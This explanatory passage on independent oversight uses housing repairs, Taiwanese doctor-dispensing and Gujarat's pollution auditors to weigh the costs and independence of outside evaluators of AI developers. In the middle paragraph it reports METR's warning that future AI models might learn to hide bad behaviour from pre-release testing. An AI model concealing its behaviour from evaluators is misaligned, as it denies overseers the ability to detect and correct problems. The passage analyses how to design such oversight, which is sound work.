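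The harm from delay is harder to estimate. If an independent assessment takes three months, tenants with broken boilers wait three months longer unless the housing office starts on the obvious repairs in the meantime. The delay is easier to justify before a ten-year contract than before a one-week trial that the office can cancel.

How much knowledge a handover loses depends on the work. In Taiwan, doctors with their own pharmacies showed no clear savings in treating diabetes, high blood pressure or acute respiratory infections, so combining prescribing and dispensing seems to have brought little benefit to offset the extra prescribing. An AI developer, by contrast, holds information that outsiders need. METR warned that future models might learn to hide bad behaviour, and that testing a model just before release cannot rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.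 Yet to get sensitive information from OpenAI, METR had to accept an agreement that gave the company a say over publication. An outsider without such an agreement could publish freely but would know less.

A separate checker can also come to depend on the organisation it checks, as Gujarat's auditors did despite a rule that made them change clients after three years. An evaluator that needs early access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer, even if the developer doesn't pay it. The Gujarat researchers reduced this problem by having engineers from colleges check the auditors' work. The colleges held a different class of licence and could never audit those plants themselves, so they had no clients there to lose.
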